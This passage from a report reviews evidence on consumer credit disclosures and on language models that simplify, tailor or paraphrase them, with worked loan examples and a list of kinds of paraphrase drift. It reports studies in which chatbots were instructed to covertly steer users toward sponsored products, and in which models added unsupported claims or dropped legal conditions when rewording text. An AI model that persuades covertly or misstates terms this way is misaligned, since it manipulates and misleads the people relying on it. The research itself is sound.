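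The kind of explanation made a significant difference, but the effect depended on the kind of error. A simple list of the data that the algorithm had used helped people challenge flawed logic but made incorrect data harder to spot, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary from an Australian finance industry body. The second result is surprising, because such a list would seem to be what an applicant needs to find a mistake in the data.

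Participants also welcomed extra information about the algorithm and felt more confident disagreeing with it, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025). A lender that measured only satisfaction would probably have picked the longer explanation, even for applicants it made worse at finding errors. The differences do not seem to come from confused people giving up, since dropout rates were similar across explanations, according to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025).

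### Do they choose differently?

Consumers can understand a cost without acting on it, and here researchers can check what they did against bank records. The most encouraging result comes from payday lending. US payday lenders charge about $15 to $17 for each $100 borrowed until the next payday, and many customers renew the loan several times, paying the fee each time.

Bertrand and Morse worked with a national chain in 2008. In 77 stores across 11 states, staff handed over the cash in envelopes with different printing on randomly chosen days. Some customers got the lender's ordinary envelope. The others got one of these messages:

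- The APR of a typical payday loan (443%) beside the rates on a credit card (16%), a car loan (18%) and a subprime mortgage (10%).
- The cost in dollars of borrowing $300, which was $45 for two weeks and $270 for three months, against $2.50 and $15 on a credit card.
- A simple graphic of how many times people typically renew a payday loan before paying it off.

In the following months, customers who received the ordinary envelope took a payday loan in 54.2% of pay cycles. Customers who had seen the dollar costs did so in 5.9 percentage points fewer cycles, a fall of 11%. They also borrowed $55 less per cycle on average, including cycles in which they borrowed nothing. A savings planner that some customers received with the cash had no effect.

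The experiment is only weak evidence that people respond to dollars and not to percentages, though the dollar message is often cited as proof. That message was the only one with a reliable effect on whether people borrowed, but the three effects were too close together for Bertrand and Morse to rule out that they were equal. Only 1,441 of the 6,538 customers agreed to take part, and the records cover about four months. Customers might also have gone to a rival lender. The effect was about as large in areas with few or no competitors, which makes this less likely, but the larger of those samples had only 245 people.

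Credit card disclosures have had smaller effects. The US CARD Act of 2009 requires each statement to show the monthly payment that would clear the balance in three years. For a $3,000 balance at the average APR of 16.5%, that payment is about $111. A typical minimum payment of 2% is $60, and a customer who kept paying $60 would need almost seven years to clear the balance.

Agarwal and colleagues compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the CARD Act did not cover, across about 160 million accounts before and after the repayment box appeared in February 2010. The share of consumer accounts paying roughly the amount that would clear the balance in three years rose by 0.4 percentage points, from a base of 5.3%. Among accounts with balances over $1,000, it rose by about 0.8 points. A separate study by Benjamin Keys and Jialan Wang found that fewer than 1% of consumers who saw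 the suggested payment adopted it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Assessing the Utility of CARD Act Disclosures* (2016).

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the most this could save by making the generous assumption that everyone who switched had previously been paying nothing. Each would then save about $24 a year in interest, and the whole country at most $57 million, or 0.0076% of its $744 billion in card debt. The same law also restricted card fees directly, and fees fell by 5.3% of balances for customers with low credit scores and by 0.5% for those with better scores. Even the smaller drop was more than sixty times the most that the box could have saved. The economists found no sign that lenders made up for the lost fees by raising interest or cutting credit.

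This comparison may be the strongest evidence for Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view that lawmakers choose disclosure when a stricter rule would do more. It does not quite show that the box failed, because the box costs almost nothing to print.

The largest experiment on messages to borrowers took place in Mexico, where the banking regulator was considering requiring banks to send customers personalised warnings. The regulator paired Seira and colleagues with a large bank, which in February 2011 sent seven different messages to random subsets of 167,190 cards belonging to its riskier customers. Each message arrived alone in an envelope that looked like the one used for monthly statements.

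A message telling customers their own interest rate had no detectable effect on debt, late payment, account closures or switching to another bank, even though almost none of them knew their rate. The sample was large enough to rule out all but very small effects. Another message, much like the American box, gave the number of months it would take to pay off the debt, and late payment rose slightly.

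Messages that compared customers with similar people had larger effects. A picture that placed the customer in a high-risk group cut late payment by 8.2% of its average level, or a little under one percentage point. An explicit warning about overconfidence reduced debt by 0.7%. These effects lasted a month or two.

In the interest-rate result, it seems likely that people saw the rate and either could not judge whether it was high or could not afford to do anything about it. Unopened envelopes are a less likely explanation, because the high-risk picture arrived in the same kind of envelope and changed behaviour, so a fair number of people must have opened theirs.

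### Do sellers change what they offer?

If disclosure works by changing how sellers behave, most of the studies above measure the wrong thing. Defenders' favourite example is the hygiene grade that Los Angeles County began giving restaurants to display in their windows in January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting for years, so only the publicity was new.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied restaurant hygiene grade cards using inspection records, hospital admissions and tax data on the revenue of 13,544 restaurants. They found that the cards raised hygiene scores by about 5%. Revenue did not respond to hygiene before the cards were introduced, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. They also reported a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness.

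In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates they examined over introducing similar schemes elsewhere. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider had once treated the grades as a symbol of successful simplification. Ho and colleagues had planned to use the 20% figure to design a trial for Seattle, but became suspicious of it when their calculations suggested that illness data were too noisy to detect an effect of that size.

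They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found another explanation. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state a few years before grading began, and illness was already falling from that peak. When they applied the original method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, it produced almost the same apparent effect. After they also corrected the statistical model, the effect disappeared.

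Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, replied that the fall still holds when compared with central and northern California. They acknowledged that it is insignificant compared with the rest of southern California, and suggested that restaurants in neighbouring counties might also have improved. That is possible, but the outbreak explains the same numbers without assuming any such improvement.

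Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the revenue result still suggests that diners used the grades. The result on scores is less certain than before, because inspectors may have become more lenient once a low score could hurt a business. Jin and Leslie had raised this possibility and relied on the illness data to answer it.

A later experiment with hygiene scores supports the idea that intermediaries can help. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, measured what happened when the city's scores appeared on restaurants' Yelp pages. According to its abstract, purchase intentions fell by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher scores. An alert shown only for the worst offenders reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received an alert became less likely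 to get a second one. The intermediary did need the government's disclosure here, because the scores came from city inspections.

Evidence on lenders is thinner. One study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite found no measurable improvement in credit card interest rates after a 1988 US disclosure law. A study by Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, which Seira and colleagues summarise, is more favourable to disclosure. In 1981 the US relaxed enforcement of Truth in Lending for finance companies but not for banks. Average rates did not differ, but borrowers who tend to underestimate APRs became more likely to overpay at the finance companies. Disclosure rules may thus protect the most confused borrowers by making them harder to exploit, even if they never learn what an APR is.

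### When a disclosure makes things worse

Ben-Shahar points to research on conflicts of interest, where a disclosure meant to correct one bias can set off another. In the best-known example, a laboratory experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar with advice from people who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to compensate, which left the guessers worse off than if they hadn't been told.

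Advisers may have felt entitled to exaggerate after giving fair warning, or they may have expected people to discount their advice and exaggerated to compensate. Estimating the value of a jar of coins is very different from choosing a mortgage with a broker, so the experiment shows how a disclosure could backfire but not how often this happens.

The Mexican messages backfired among customers who were shown a picture placing them in a low-risk group. Their late payments rose by 7.6% of the average level, apparently because the message reassured them. A chatbot that tells worried borrowers their debts are normal could easily have the same effect.

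Text that nobody reads can also harm consumers later. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies on how ordinary people respond to contracts that a seller obtained through deception. When consumers discovered the deception, clauses they had ignored at signing still had a significant and damaging psychological effect on them. So a disclosure that fails to inform consumers can still benefit the seller.

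### What the successes share

Three features recur in accounts of successful disclosure: few items, a concrete comparison and delivery at the moment of choice. The studies above only partly fit this pattern.

| Disclosure | Few items? | Concrete comparison? | When did it arrive? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype mortgage form (Lacko and Pappalardo) | No, three pages with a summary | Yes, two loans side by side | In a test | 80% of questions right instead of 61% |
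| Payday costs in dollars (Bertrand and Morse) | Yes | Yes, with a credit card | With the cash, after signing | Borrowing fell from 54.2% of pay cycles by 5.9 points |
| Card repayment box (Agarwal and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, with the minimum payment | With the bill | 0.4 points more accounts paid the suggested amount |
| Interest rate by post (Seira and colleagues) | Yes | No | Between decisions | Nothing |
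| High-risk picture by post (Seira and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, with similar customers | Between decisions | Late payment fell by 8.2% for a month or two |
| Hygiene grades (Jin and Leslie) | Yes, one letter | Yes, with other restaurants | At the door | An A earned 5% more than a B |
| Hygiene alerts on Yelp (*Digitizing Disclosure*) | Yes | Only the worst restaurants had one | While choosing | Purchase intentions fell by a further 9% |

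The evidence is strongest for disclosures that give people something to compare a figure with. Nearly all the messages that changed behaviour did this, while showing the interest rate alone had no effect. This also helps explain the trouble with the APR, which is usually shown alone. Participants in the FCA's experiment on cost-of-credit information understood the APR poorly but relied on it anyway.

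The evidence that timing matters is weaker than it looks. The payday customers saw the dollar costs after they had signed for the loan, and the full effect on borrowing took at least one more pay cycle to appear. The card repayment box has all three features, since it contains a few figures, compares one payment with another and arrives with the bill, but few cardholders changed their behavior in response.

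The difference may lie in what consumers have to do to act on the information. Someone who sees a C in a restaurant window can go to another restaurant at no cost, but someone who wants to follow the advice on a card statement has to find another $51 each month. If so, even the best-designed disclosure will do little for a borrower with no money and no alternative. A good explanation of a bad loan may leave the borrower better informed but with the same loan.

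These studies are not conclusive, because none varied the features one at a time. Bertrand and Morse say that each of their messages mixes several psychological principles, and all seven Mexican messages came in the same kind of envelope. The comprehension tests measured people taking part in research, and the studies of behaviour seldom checked what people had understood. The pattern is a reasonable starting point for designing a disclosure, but the finished disclosure would still need testing.

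The FCA reviewed online loan applications in 2025 and found that shorter, simpler language and explanatory videos had helped customers understand, according to Credit Connect's *FCA calls for an improvement to digital loan processes* (2025). It also criticised some lenders for application processes with too little friction, meaning too few points at which a borrower has to stop and think. This is a difficulty for a business whose chatbot is meant to make borrowing quicker.

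A field trial in Mexico may offer a better test of comparison. The country's central bank is working with researchers to evaluate a platform where borrowers can compare credit offers from different lenders, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Assessing the Impact of a Centralized Credit Comparison Platform*. Results are due in 2027.

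## Does tailoring by a model make a disclosure more useful?

Most disclosures that researchers have tested give every consumer the same text. In 2014, the legal scholars Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz proposed improving disclosures by using data about consumers to choose which information each one receives. Porat later developed the idea in *Personalized Law* (2021), written with Ben-Shahar, whose criticism of standard disclosure had not ruled out personalized disclosure.

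Busch, in *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law* (2026), explains why disclosure is a promising place to try tailoring. Standard disclosures are too long and often have little to do with the consumer's situation, and a personalised one could be shorter and more relevant. For example, a lender could say more about the cost of withdrawing to someone who plans to spend the money tomorrow.

Tailoring disclosures used to be impractical because someone had to write and check every version. A language model can write a new version for each borrower in seconds. It can lower the reading level, switch languages, choose which points to explain, and answer follow-up questions such as "What happens if I lose my job in month ten?"

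### Whose model does the tailoring?

Busch distinguishes tailoring by traders or regulators (the supply side) from tailoring by consumers and their AI agents (the demand side). A lender's model has the contract and perhaps the borrower's account history, but the lender earns money when the borrower signs. The borrower's own assistant may have details of the borrower's life, such as a new baby or other debts, and normally has no financial stake in the loan.

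A lender whose model rewrites the standard form may also fail to deliver what the law requires, whereas a borrower's assistant works on a form the lender has already delivered.

Lenders' models and general-purpose assistants may become less distinct, because the companies that run the assistants also want revenue. Several are already experimenting with sponsored content in chats, according to *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). An assistant that earns a commission on loans has the same conflict of interest as a lender.

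### Simpler wording

The largest test of simplification comes from Google. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) gave 4,563 people short extracts in the original, in a version simplified by Google's Gemini model, or in both. The 31 extracts came from six areas, including personal finance and legal documents such as housing contracts. Participants did not read extracts from a field they had studied.

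The researchers had tuned the model's instructions over 824 rounds. In each round, other Gemini models scored the output for readability and for any information lost, added or distorted. The findings therefore reflect careful simplification, which may be better than what customers get by typing "explain this simply".

Readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for medical research papers but only 5.5 for finance and 3.5 for law. Since the overall gain was 3.9 points, biology and literature together must have shown no gain or a slight loss, yet readers became more confident in their answers in both areas.

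Simplifying medical papers may have helped most because they were the hardest to understand. Scores tended to improve most on questions that few people could answer from the original. A loan form has more in common with the finance and law extracts, so a gain of about four or five points is a reasonable guess. Even that may be optimistic, because a borrower has to search a long credit agreement for answers, while the researchers kept the extracts short after pilots suggested that long texts turned the task into a search.

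The FCA tested how well generative AI could simplify financial terms. *Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) describes two pilots. In the first, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models now several generations old, defined 241 terms and gave an example for each. The human-written definitions suited readers aged 14 to 16, while GPT-4's best ones suited readers aged 9 or 10. FCA staff rated the definitions for accuracy, and 82% to 96% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, depending on the model and the instructions.

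The instruction to use language suitable for an eight-year-old led to some unhelpful analogies. One definition explained compound interest as multiplying "money fruit", although interest does not grow like a crop. Another compared an annuity to a birthday cake handed out over time, which the reader has to translate back into money.

Simple examples can mislead even when they are correct. In one example that the researchers gave the models to imitate, someone who borrows £100 at an APR of 10% pays back £110 after a year. This is true if the borrower repays everything at the end, but with twelve monthly instalments they would pay back only about £105. The example could reinforce the misunderstanding about interest that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe.

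### Summaries written for one reader

A simplified text can still be the same for everyone, whereas *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries that a model had written for individual readers. The summaries were about health, where researchers have measured comprehension more directly than in lending. Fifty American adults without medical training each read six summaries of reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence.

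Experts wrote the first three summaries. For each of the other three, the participant asked a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and the system then wrote a summary based on those questions. The average comprehension score rose from 9.03 with the expert summaries to 9.83 with the tailored ones. Twenty-seven people did better with the tailored summaries and 13 did worse.

Participants always read the expert summaries first, so some of the gain could come from practice. Asking questions may also have taught them something before they read the tailored summary, and the two sets of summaries differed in length and style. The experiment is decent evidence that asking questions and then reading a summary helps, but it cannot isolate the effect of tailoring. The participants who finished were also unusually persistent, since only 50 of the 83 people who completed the first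 stage completed the last.

The researchers also warn that personalisation increases the risk of false claims and of reinforcing readers' biases. They base this warning on a separate test in which five models wrote summaries with and without information about the reader, such as a profile. GPT-5.2 then checked the summaries for errors. One score measured whether passages from the medical literature supported the explanations a model had added. For GPT-5.2's own summaries, this score fell from 0.64 without a profile to 0.51 with one. GPT-5.2 was given only five passages for checking, and a claim they do not support can still be true, so the drop cannot be converted directly into an error rate.

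Bias reinforcement was rarer and mostly occurred when the profile was a first-person life story. It reached 6.5% of the smallest model's summaries, but the judge found none in those by GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The 50 readers never saw these summaries. The tailoring that seemed to help them was based on their own questions, while the tailoring with more unsupported claims was based on profiles and records of earlier activity. This matters for lenders, who usually have a customer's profile before the customer asks anything.

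An earlier experiment, *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo et al., 2025), was less encouraging. Readers rated model-written health summaries about as highly as human-written ones but understood them less well. The two results are compatible if a generic model summary is worse than an expert's and a tailored one is better. However, *RELAY* also used a newer model, which could explain the difference just as well.

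The result also weakens evidence based on ratings alone. In the trial *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025), 13 assessors, most of them laypeople, rated ChatGPT's summaries higher than human ones for information, readability and level of detail. These ratings do not show that anyone understood the summaries better. In *RELAY*, readers' ratings of the summaries did not correlate with their comprehension scores.

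### A chatbot instead of a page

In the FCA's second pilot, Ahmed and colleagues asked 9,305 UK adults to pick one of four savings accounts for an imaginary person who could save £200 a month, did not need the money for a year and wanted the best interest rate without investing. The right choice was a regular saver. One group got a page of questions and answers written by people, another got the same page plus a chatbot, and the third got only the chatbot.

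The chatbot was a simulation. A model had written its answers in advance, and participants could click on three prepared follow-up questions but could not type their own.

Among people given the written page, 49% chose the right account. Adding the chatbot made no real difference, but the share was 12 points lower among people who had only the chatbot. About a quarter of that group never opened it and so got no guidance. This does not fully explain the gap, because only 40% of those who opened it and clicked on at least one follow-up question chose correctly.

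Those who opened the chatbot clicked on fewer than one of the three follow-up questions on average. Being able to ask questions may be a model's greatest advantage over a printed form, but most people in this experiment barely used it, whereas participants in *RELAY* had to ask three questions.

People with only the chatbot made worse choices than those who had the written page, though they scored only two points below the latter's 85% on comprehension questions. The largest gap, six points, was on a question about the tax-free allowance for savings interest. The researchers suspect that participants failed to recognise the official term because the chatbot wrote "personal savings allowance" in lower case and without its usual abbreviation. If so, this is a small argument for keeping official terms unchanged when simplifying the text around them.

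The pilot tested one product and changed the wording and layout together. Today's chatbots are also far more capable and answer whatever the customer types, so the 12-point gap is not a good estimate of how they would perform. Another finding may stay relevant longer. People who had used the chatbot were more willing to use one for future financial decisions, even though those who had only the chatbot had made worse choices.

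Automated help can work when it is designed around the decision the consumer has to make. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier FCA trial in which a simple automated advice tool significantly improved borrowers' repayment decisions.

### What tailoring does to comparison

A disclosure can suit one borrower well and still be hard to compare with another lender's. Sheth, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Disclosure Trade-off*, tested this for the FCA with 14,766 UK adults. Each participant saw three pairs of imaginary £1,200 loans and was asked which loan in each pair would cost less to repay in total. Correct answers earned a bonus.

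Everyone saw the amount and length of each loan. Beyond that, some people saw only the APRs, while others saw the APRs plus another figure or a short explanation. One group saw an APR for one loan and the total and monthly payments for the other. Consumers would face the same mismatch if each lender, or each lender's model, chose its own way to present the cost. The FCA's annex to the study lists the loans.

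| Loans compared | Cheaper loan in total | Correct with APRs only | Change with totals added for both | Change with an APR for one loan and pounds for the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months at 29.9%; 12 months at 39.9% | 29.9% (£1,398 against £1,433) | Over 80% | +4 points | −40 points |
| 6 months at 34.9%; 3 months at 1,300% | 34.9% (£1,315 against £1,830) | Over 80% | +7 points | −15 points |
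| 6 months at 600%; 3 months at 1,300% | 1,300% (£1,830 against £2,038) | 17% | +53 points | +31 points |

Most participants assumed that a lower APR meant a lower total cost. This assumption worked for the loans in the first two rows but failed badly for those in the last. Showing the total repayable helped in every case, but a quarter of those who saw it still thought the lower-APR loan in the last row was cheaper.

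Mixed figures helped only in the last row, the only one where the loan priced in pounds was the cheaper of the two. Many participants may simply have favoured whichever loan had its price in pounds, which would produce the same pattern. If so, a lender could make a loan look cheaper by choosing the right unit. Mixed figures also made people less confident in their answers for all three pairs.

Some participants read a short note saying that the repayment period affects the total cost and that the APR is a yearly rate. The share who could define the APR rose from 38% to 45%, but they were no better at finding the cheaper loan, and in one pair of loans they did slightly worse. Chatbots are good at explaining, but in this experiment one extra number helped far more than an explanation did.

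The loans were imaginary, and participants were told to assume they could afford the payments. The experiment also tested only one way of mixing the figures and never replaced the APR with the total for both loans. So it supports showing the total alongside the APR, but not dropping the APR.

### A lower APR and a higher bill

Suppose the borrower with the 36-month offer gets another one from a different lender, for the same 6,000 euros at 0.6% a month over 60 months. The instalment formula gives:

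M = 6,000 × 0.006 / (1 − 1.006^−60) = 36 / 0.30157 = 119.37 euros

The APR is 1.006^12 − 1, or 7.4%.

| | 36 months at 0.8% a month | 60 months at 0.6% a month |
|---|---|---|
| APR | 10.0% | 7.4% |
| Monthly instalment | 192.48 euros | 119.37 euros |
| Total repaid | 6,929 euros | 7,162 euros |
| Interest | 929 euros | 1,162 euros |

The longer loan has a lower APR and a smaller instalment, yet it costs 233 euros more. All the figures are correct. The second lender charges less for each euro owed in a given month, but the borrower owes money for two more years.

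Suppose each borrower asks the second lender's chatbot what they most want to know. One asks whether they can afford the loan and hears "119.37 euros a month". Another asks whether the rate is good and hears "7.4%". Both answers are accurate and relevant, and both favour the offer that brings in more interest. Neither borrower hears the total, the only figure that favours the shorter loan.

The total is not always the best guide either. If the contract allowed extra payments without a charge, the borrower could take the 0.6% loan, pay 192.48 euros a month anyway, and finish in 35 months with about 663 euros in interest. For a borrower who can do this, the loan with the lower APR is cheaper.

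Borrowers also have to be able to afford the monthly repayments. In the last row of the FCA's loans, the loan that cost less in total required £610 a month, and the other required £340. Knowing which loan costs less in total doesn't help a household that cannot pay £610 a month. The Centre for Responsible Credit, in *Credit advertising and the FCA*, argues that the APR on a short loan indicates how high its repayments will be. It wants lenders to keep showing the APR, but always with the total amount repayable.

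The FCA acknowledged in April 2026, when it asked for views on APRs in credit advertising, that tailoring information to different products can make comparison harder. This problem seems to arise mainly when tailored text replaces the common figures. A chatbot can state the APR, the instalment and the total in every conversation about a loan and tailor everything else it says.

### When the seller wants a particular answer

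In the cases so far, the seller has been careless at worst, but Salvi and colleagues tested what happens when the model is used to sell something. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models. A fifth of the books, chosen at random, were secretly "sponsored", so on average they were no better or worse than the rest.

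People using the search page, which moved sponsored books up the list, picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. The figure was 26.8% with a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% when the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose them. Only 22% of the people in this last group noticed any bias.

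The researchers warned another group in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and they labeled each of those books "Sponsored." Even with this clear, prominent disclosure at the moment of choice, 55.5% picked a sponsored book, and the drop from 61.2% was not statistically significant.

Choosing the wrong e-book costs little, and people may be more careful with a loan. The study also had no human sales staff, so it cannot show that a chatbot is worse than a persuasive employee. People were equally willing to keep their book instead of taking a dollar whether or not the chatbot had persuaded them. But when the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot.

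A lender that would never tell its chatbot to push the more expensive loan could still end up with a persuasive chatbot if it keeps whichever version closes the most sales. Nutun, the South African debt collector, already adjusts how harsh its agent is according to what it collects. The UK's Consumer Duty would count against a chatbot that steered customers towards bad outcomes, but someone would first have to spot the steering, which is harder if no two customers get the same text.

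### Privacy and unequal treatment

To personalise a disclosure, a business has to know something about the person reading it, and the most useful facts are often the most sensitive. Knowing that a borrower has missed payments elsewhere or struggles to read would help a model explain the late fee, but it would also help a salesperson find an easy target. In a sample of comments from the FCA's savings pilot, people who had only the chatbot were more likely than the others to worry about whether what they shared would stay confidential.

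A model may not need much personal data to tailor a disclosure, though. The readers in *RELAY* got tailored summaries by asking questions. *RELAY* found no reliable link between how much readers gained and their education, health literacy, familiarity with the topic, age or sex. With only 50 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but the result is still a reason to let customers ask questions before building a profile of them. A consumer's own assistant could also use private information without passing it to the lender, although the company that runs the assistant might then hold it.

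The fairness objection is harder to answer. Two people with the same loan could get different explanations because a model guessed, from their spelling or postcode, that one of them was less sophisticated. If the guess is wrong, that person gets a worse disclosure and has no way to know. Supporters of personalisation can reply that a badly written uniform form already serves good readers better than poor ones. But the uniform prototype mortgage form that Lacko and Pappalardo tested helped borrowers with good and poor credit about equally. One better form may therefore provide some of the benefit that people expect from personalisation.

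### Disclosures written for machines

Busch's own proposal relies on AI agents acting for consumers. An agent can read a hundred pages as easily as one and pick out what matters to its user. If agents do more of the reading, information overload becomes a much weaker objection to mandated disclosure.

Lawmakers could respond by relaxing disclosure duties, since an agent can gather information from sources such as reviews and comparison sites. Busch thinks this would shift too much risk to consumers, whose protection would then depend on the quality of their agent. He prefers to make traders provide more detailed information, structured for software to read. EU law has begun to do this. The Digital Services Act requires some information in a machine-readable format, and digital product passports, which record details such as a product's materials and repair options, are due to become mandatory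 for various products between 2026 and 2030.

For the two loans, each lender would publish the amount, monthly rate, number of instalments, late fee and withdrawal terms as labelled data. The borrower's assistant could then calculate the APR and the total for both, so the borrower could compare the loans even if the lenders advertised different figures. Borrowers without an assistant would still need a form they could read.

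Busch leaves open whether AI agents have biases like those of human consumers. There is some evidence on this from a simulation of travel booking. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, had one model play a travel agency whose aim was to maximise commission and write a message recommending a package. Another model read the message on the traveller's behalf and scored how well the package seemed to fit, how far it trusted the message, and how risky and urgent the purchase felt. A formula then decided whether the traveller accepted:

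value − price + adjustment ≥ threshold

The adjustment is a weighted sum of the four scores, scaled to the traveller's budget and capped at 5% of it. Perceived fit has the largest weight, and perceived risk counts against the purchase. For comparison, the same reader model scored a plain template that gave only the total price, the commission rate and the extras. The traveller and the package stayed the same, so any difference between the two decisions must come from the wording or from what the message left out.

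Liu ran 143 of these paired tests. With Alibaba's Qwen model as the reader, the agency's sales message also raised acceptances, by 7.7 percentage points, or 11 extra bookings. With Meta's Llama model the rise was 3.5 points, too small to be statistically reliable, but in a larger run of 270 pairs the increase was 3.0 points and reliable.

These figures probably overstate how often real bookings would change. Liu chose packages close to the threshold, where a message could change the decision. The weights in the formula were fixed in advance rather than estimated from real travellers. The models were small and are now old, and stronger assistants may be harder to influence.

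The plain template was not neutral. After reading it, Llama gave the packages an average fit score of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1, while Qwen gave them 0.01. When Liu gave the messages much more weight in the formula, the template alone was enough for Llama's travellers to accept every package. The template began with the word "Recommend", which may have influenced Llama. Even so, two consumers could receive the same required facts and get opposite advice because they use different assistants. A regulator prescribing disclosures for machines would have to test them on the assistants people use, and retest them when those assistants change.

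## How does paraphrase change what a disclosure says?

Tailoring a disclosure usually means rewording it, and any rewording, by a person or a model, can change its legal or factual meaning. This change is called paraphrase drift. It is harder to spot than an invented fact because the new sentence still resembles the correct one. For the example loan, a chatbot that quotes "0.8% interest" has only left out the words "a month", whereas a 4% rate would be made up.

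### Seven kinds of drift

The second column below contains sentences that the lender of the 6,000 euros might have to give the borrower. The third column contains invented examples of how a model could plausibly reword them.

| Kind of drift | Required sentence | Plausible rewording | Could the borrower notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost unit | "The borrowing rate is 0.8% a month." | "You pay 0.8% interest." | Yes, by adding up the instalments |
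| Lost condition | "You may withdraw within 14 days, but must repay the loan with interest within 30 days of giving notice." | "You can cancel within two weeks at no cost." | Only by reading the form |
| Changed modal verb | "After withdrawing, you must repay the loan within 30 days." | "After withdrawing, you can repay the loan within 30 days." | Only by reading the form closely |
| Legal term swapped for a near-synonym | "The annual percentage rate is 10.0%." | "The interest rate is 10.0%." | Hardly, even with the form |
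| Rounded figure | "Each instalment is 192.48 euros." | "You'd pay about 190 euros a month." | Yes, because of the word "about" |
| Softer tone | "The lender charges 25 euros for each late payment." | "If a payment slips your mind, there's just a small 25-euro fee each time." | No, because the facts are right |
| Added reassurance | "You may withdraw within 14 days." | "You can withdraw within 14 days, so there's no risk in signing today." | Only by seeing that the form makes no such promise |

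Without the unit, a borrower who takes 0.8% for a yearly rate would expect to pay about 74 euros in interest over the three years, and one who takes it for a single charge would expect 48 euros. The actual interest is 929 euros. Borrowers could discover the problem by multiplying the monthly payment of 192.48 euros by 36, if they think to do it.

In the lost condition, changing "14 days" to "two weeks" is harmless, but the rewording omits the interest and, more seriously, the duty to repay 6,000 euros within 30 days.

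Changing a modal verb such as "may", "must" or "will" can turn a duty into an option, or the reverse, while leaving the rest of the sentence intact. In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, swapping "must" with "may", "before" with "after" or "the insurer" with "the insured". The edited sentences had a different legal force but still shared about 93% of their words with the originals. A borrower who skims a chatbot's paraphrase of a disclosure and then the form itself would probably think they match.

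Replacing "annual percentage rate" with "interest rate" is harmless on this loan because interest is the only cost that the APR includes. If the lender deducted a 100-euro set-up fee from the money it paid out, the APR would rise to 11.3% while the interest rate stayed at 10.0%. A borrower comparing two lenders' "interest rates" would then miss the fee.

Words that are synonyms in everyday use can also have different legal meanings. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) explains that in Quebec, an automobile moves by mechanical force, while a vehicle can move by mechanical or human force. A bicycle is therefore a vehicle but not an automobile, so a model that replaces one word with the other in an insurance policy changes what the policy covers, and only someone who knows the definitions would notice.

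Rounding a monthly payment of 192.48 euros to 190 understates the total by 89 euros. A borrower who set up a standing order for 190 euros would underpay every month and risk the late fee each time.

The softer sentence about that fee is accurate, but a borrower who paid late once a quarter would still owe 300 euros. The added reassurance is worse because signing does carry a risk. In the Mexican credit card experiment, customers made more late payments after receiving a message that placed them in a low-risk group.

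### What happened to real contracts

In an early study of consumer contracts, *How Smart are Smart Readers?*, Arbel and Becher (2023) tested whether language models could read small print on consumers' behalf. The models shortened contracts by 66.9% and cut reading time by 14 minutes and 41 seconds. They also made college-level text readable for fifth-graders, who are about 10 or 11. Arbel and Becher concluded that these changes did not considerably compromise the essential information.

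According to a machine-written summary on Arbel's website (2024), the fifth-grade reading level was achieved by the best performer, an early version of Claude. Across all the models, the schooling needed to read the contracts fell on average by only about a year and a half, and some models made the contracts harder to read. The models had been told to make the text simpler and shorter without losing information.

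The researchers also had GPT-4 simplify individual clauses, and several of its changes match the kinds of drift described above. Netflix's terms made payments non-refundable "to the extent permitted by the applicable law". GPT-4 dropped this qualification, so a subscriber in a country that requires refunds could conclude that none was available. GPT-4 also dropped the customer's right to complain to state or federal agencies from the Wall Street Journal's arbitration clause, which sends most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. In both cases, readers would believe they had fewer rights than they did.

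A Spotify clause limited the company's liability for "consequential" damages, a legal term for losses that follow indirectly from a breach. GPT-4 called them "follow-on" damages. That phrase is a fair description in everyday English but has no settled legal meaning. Arbel warns that consumers could suffer if a court adopted the simplified wording.

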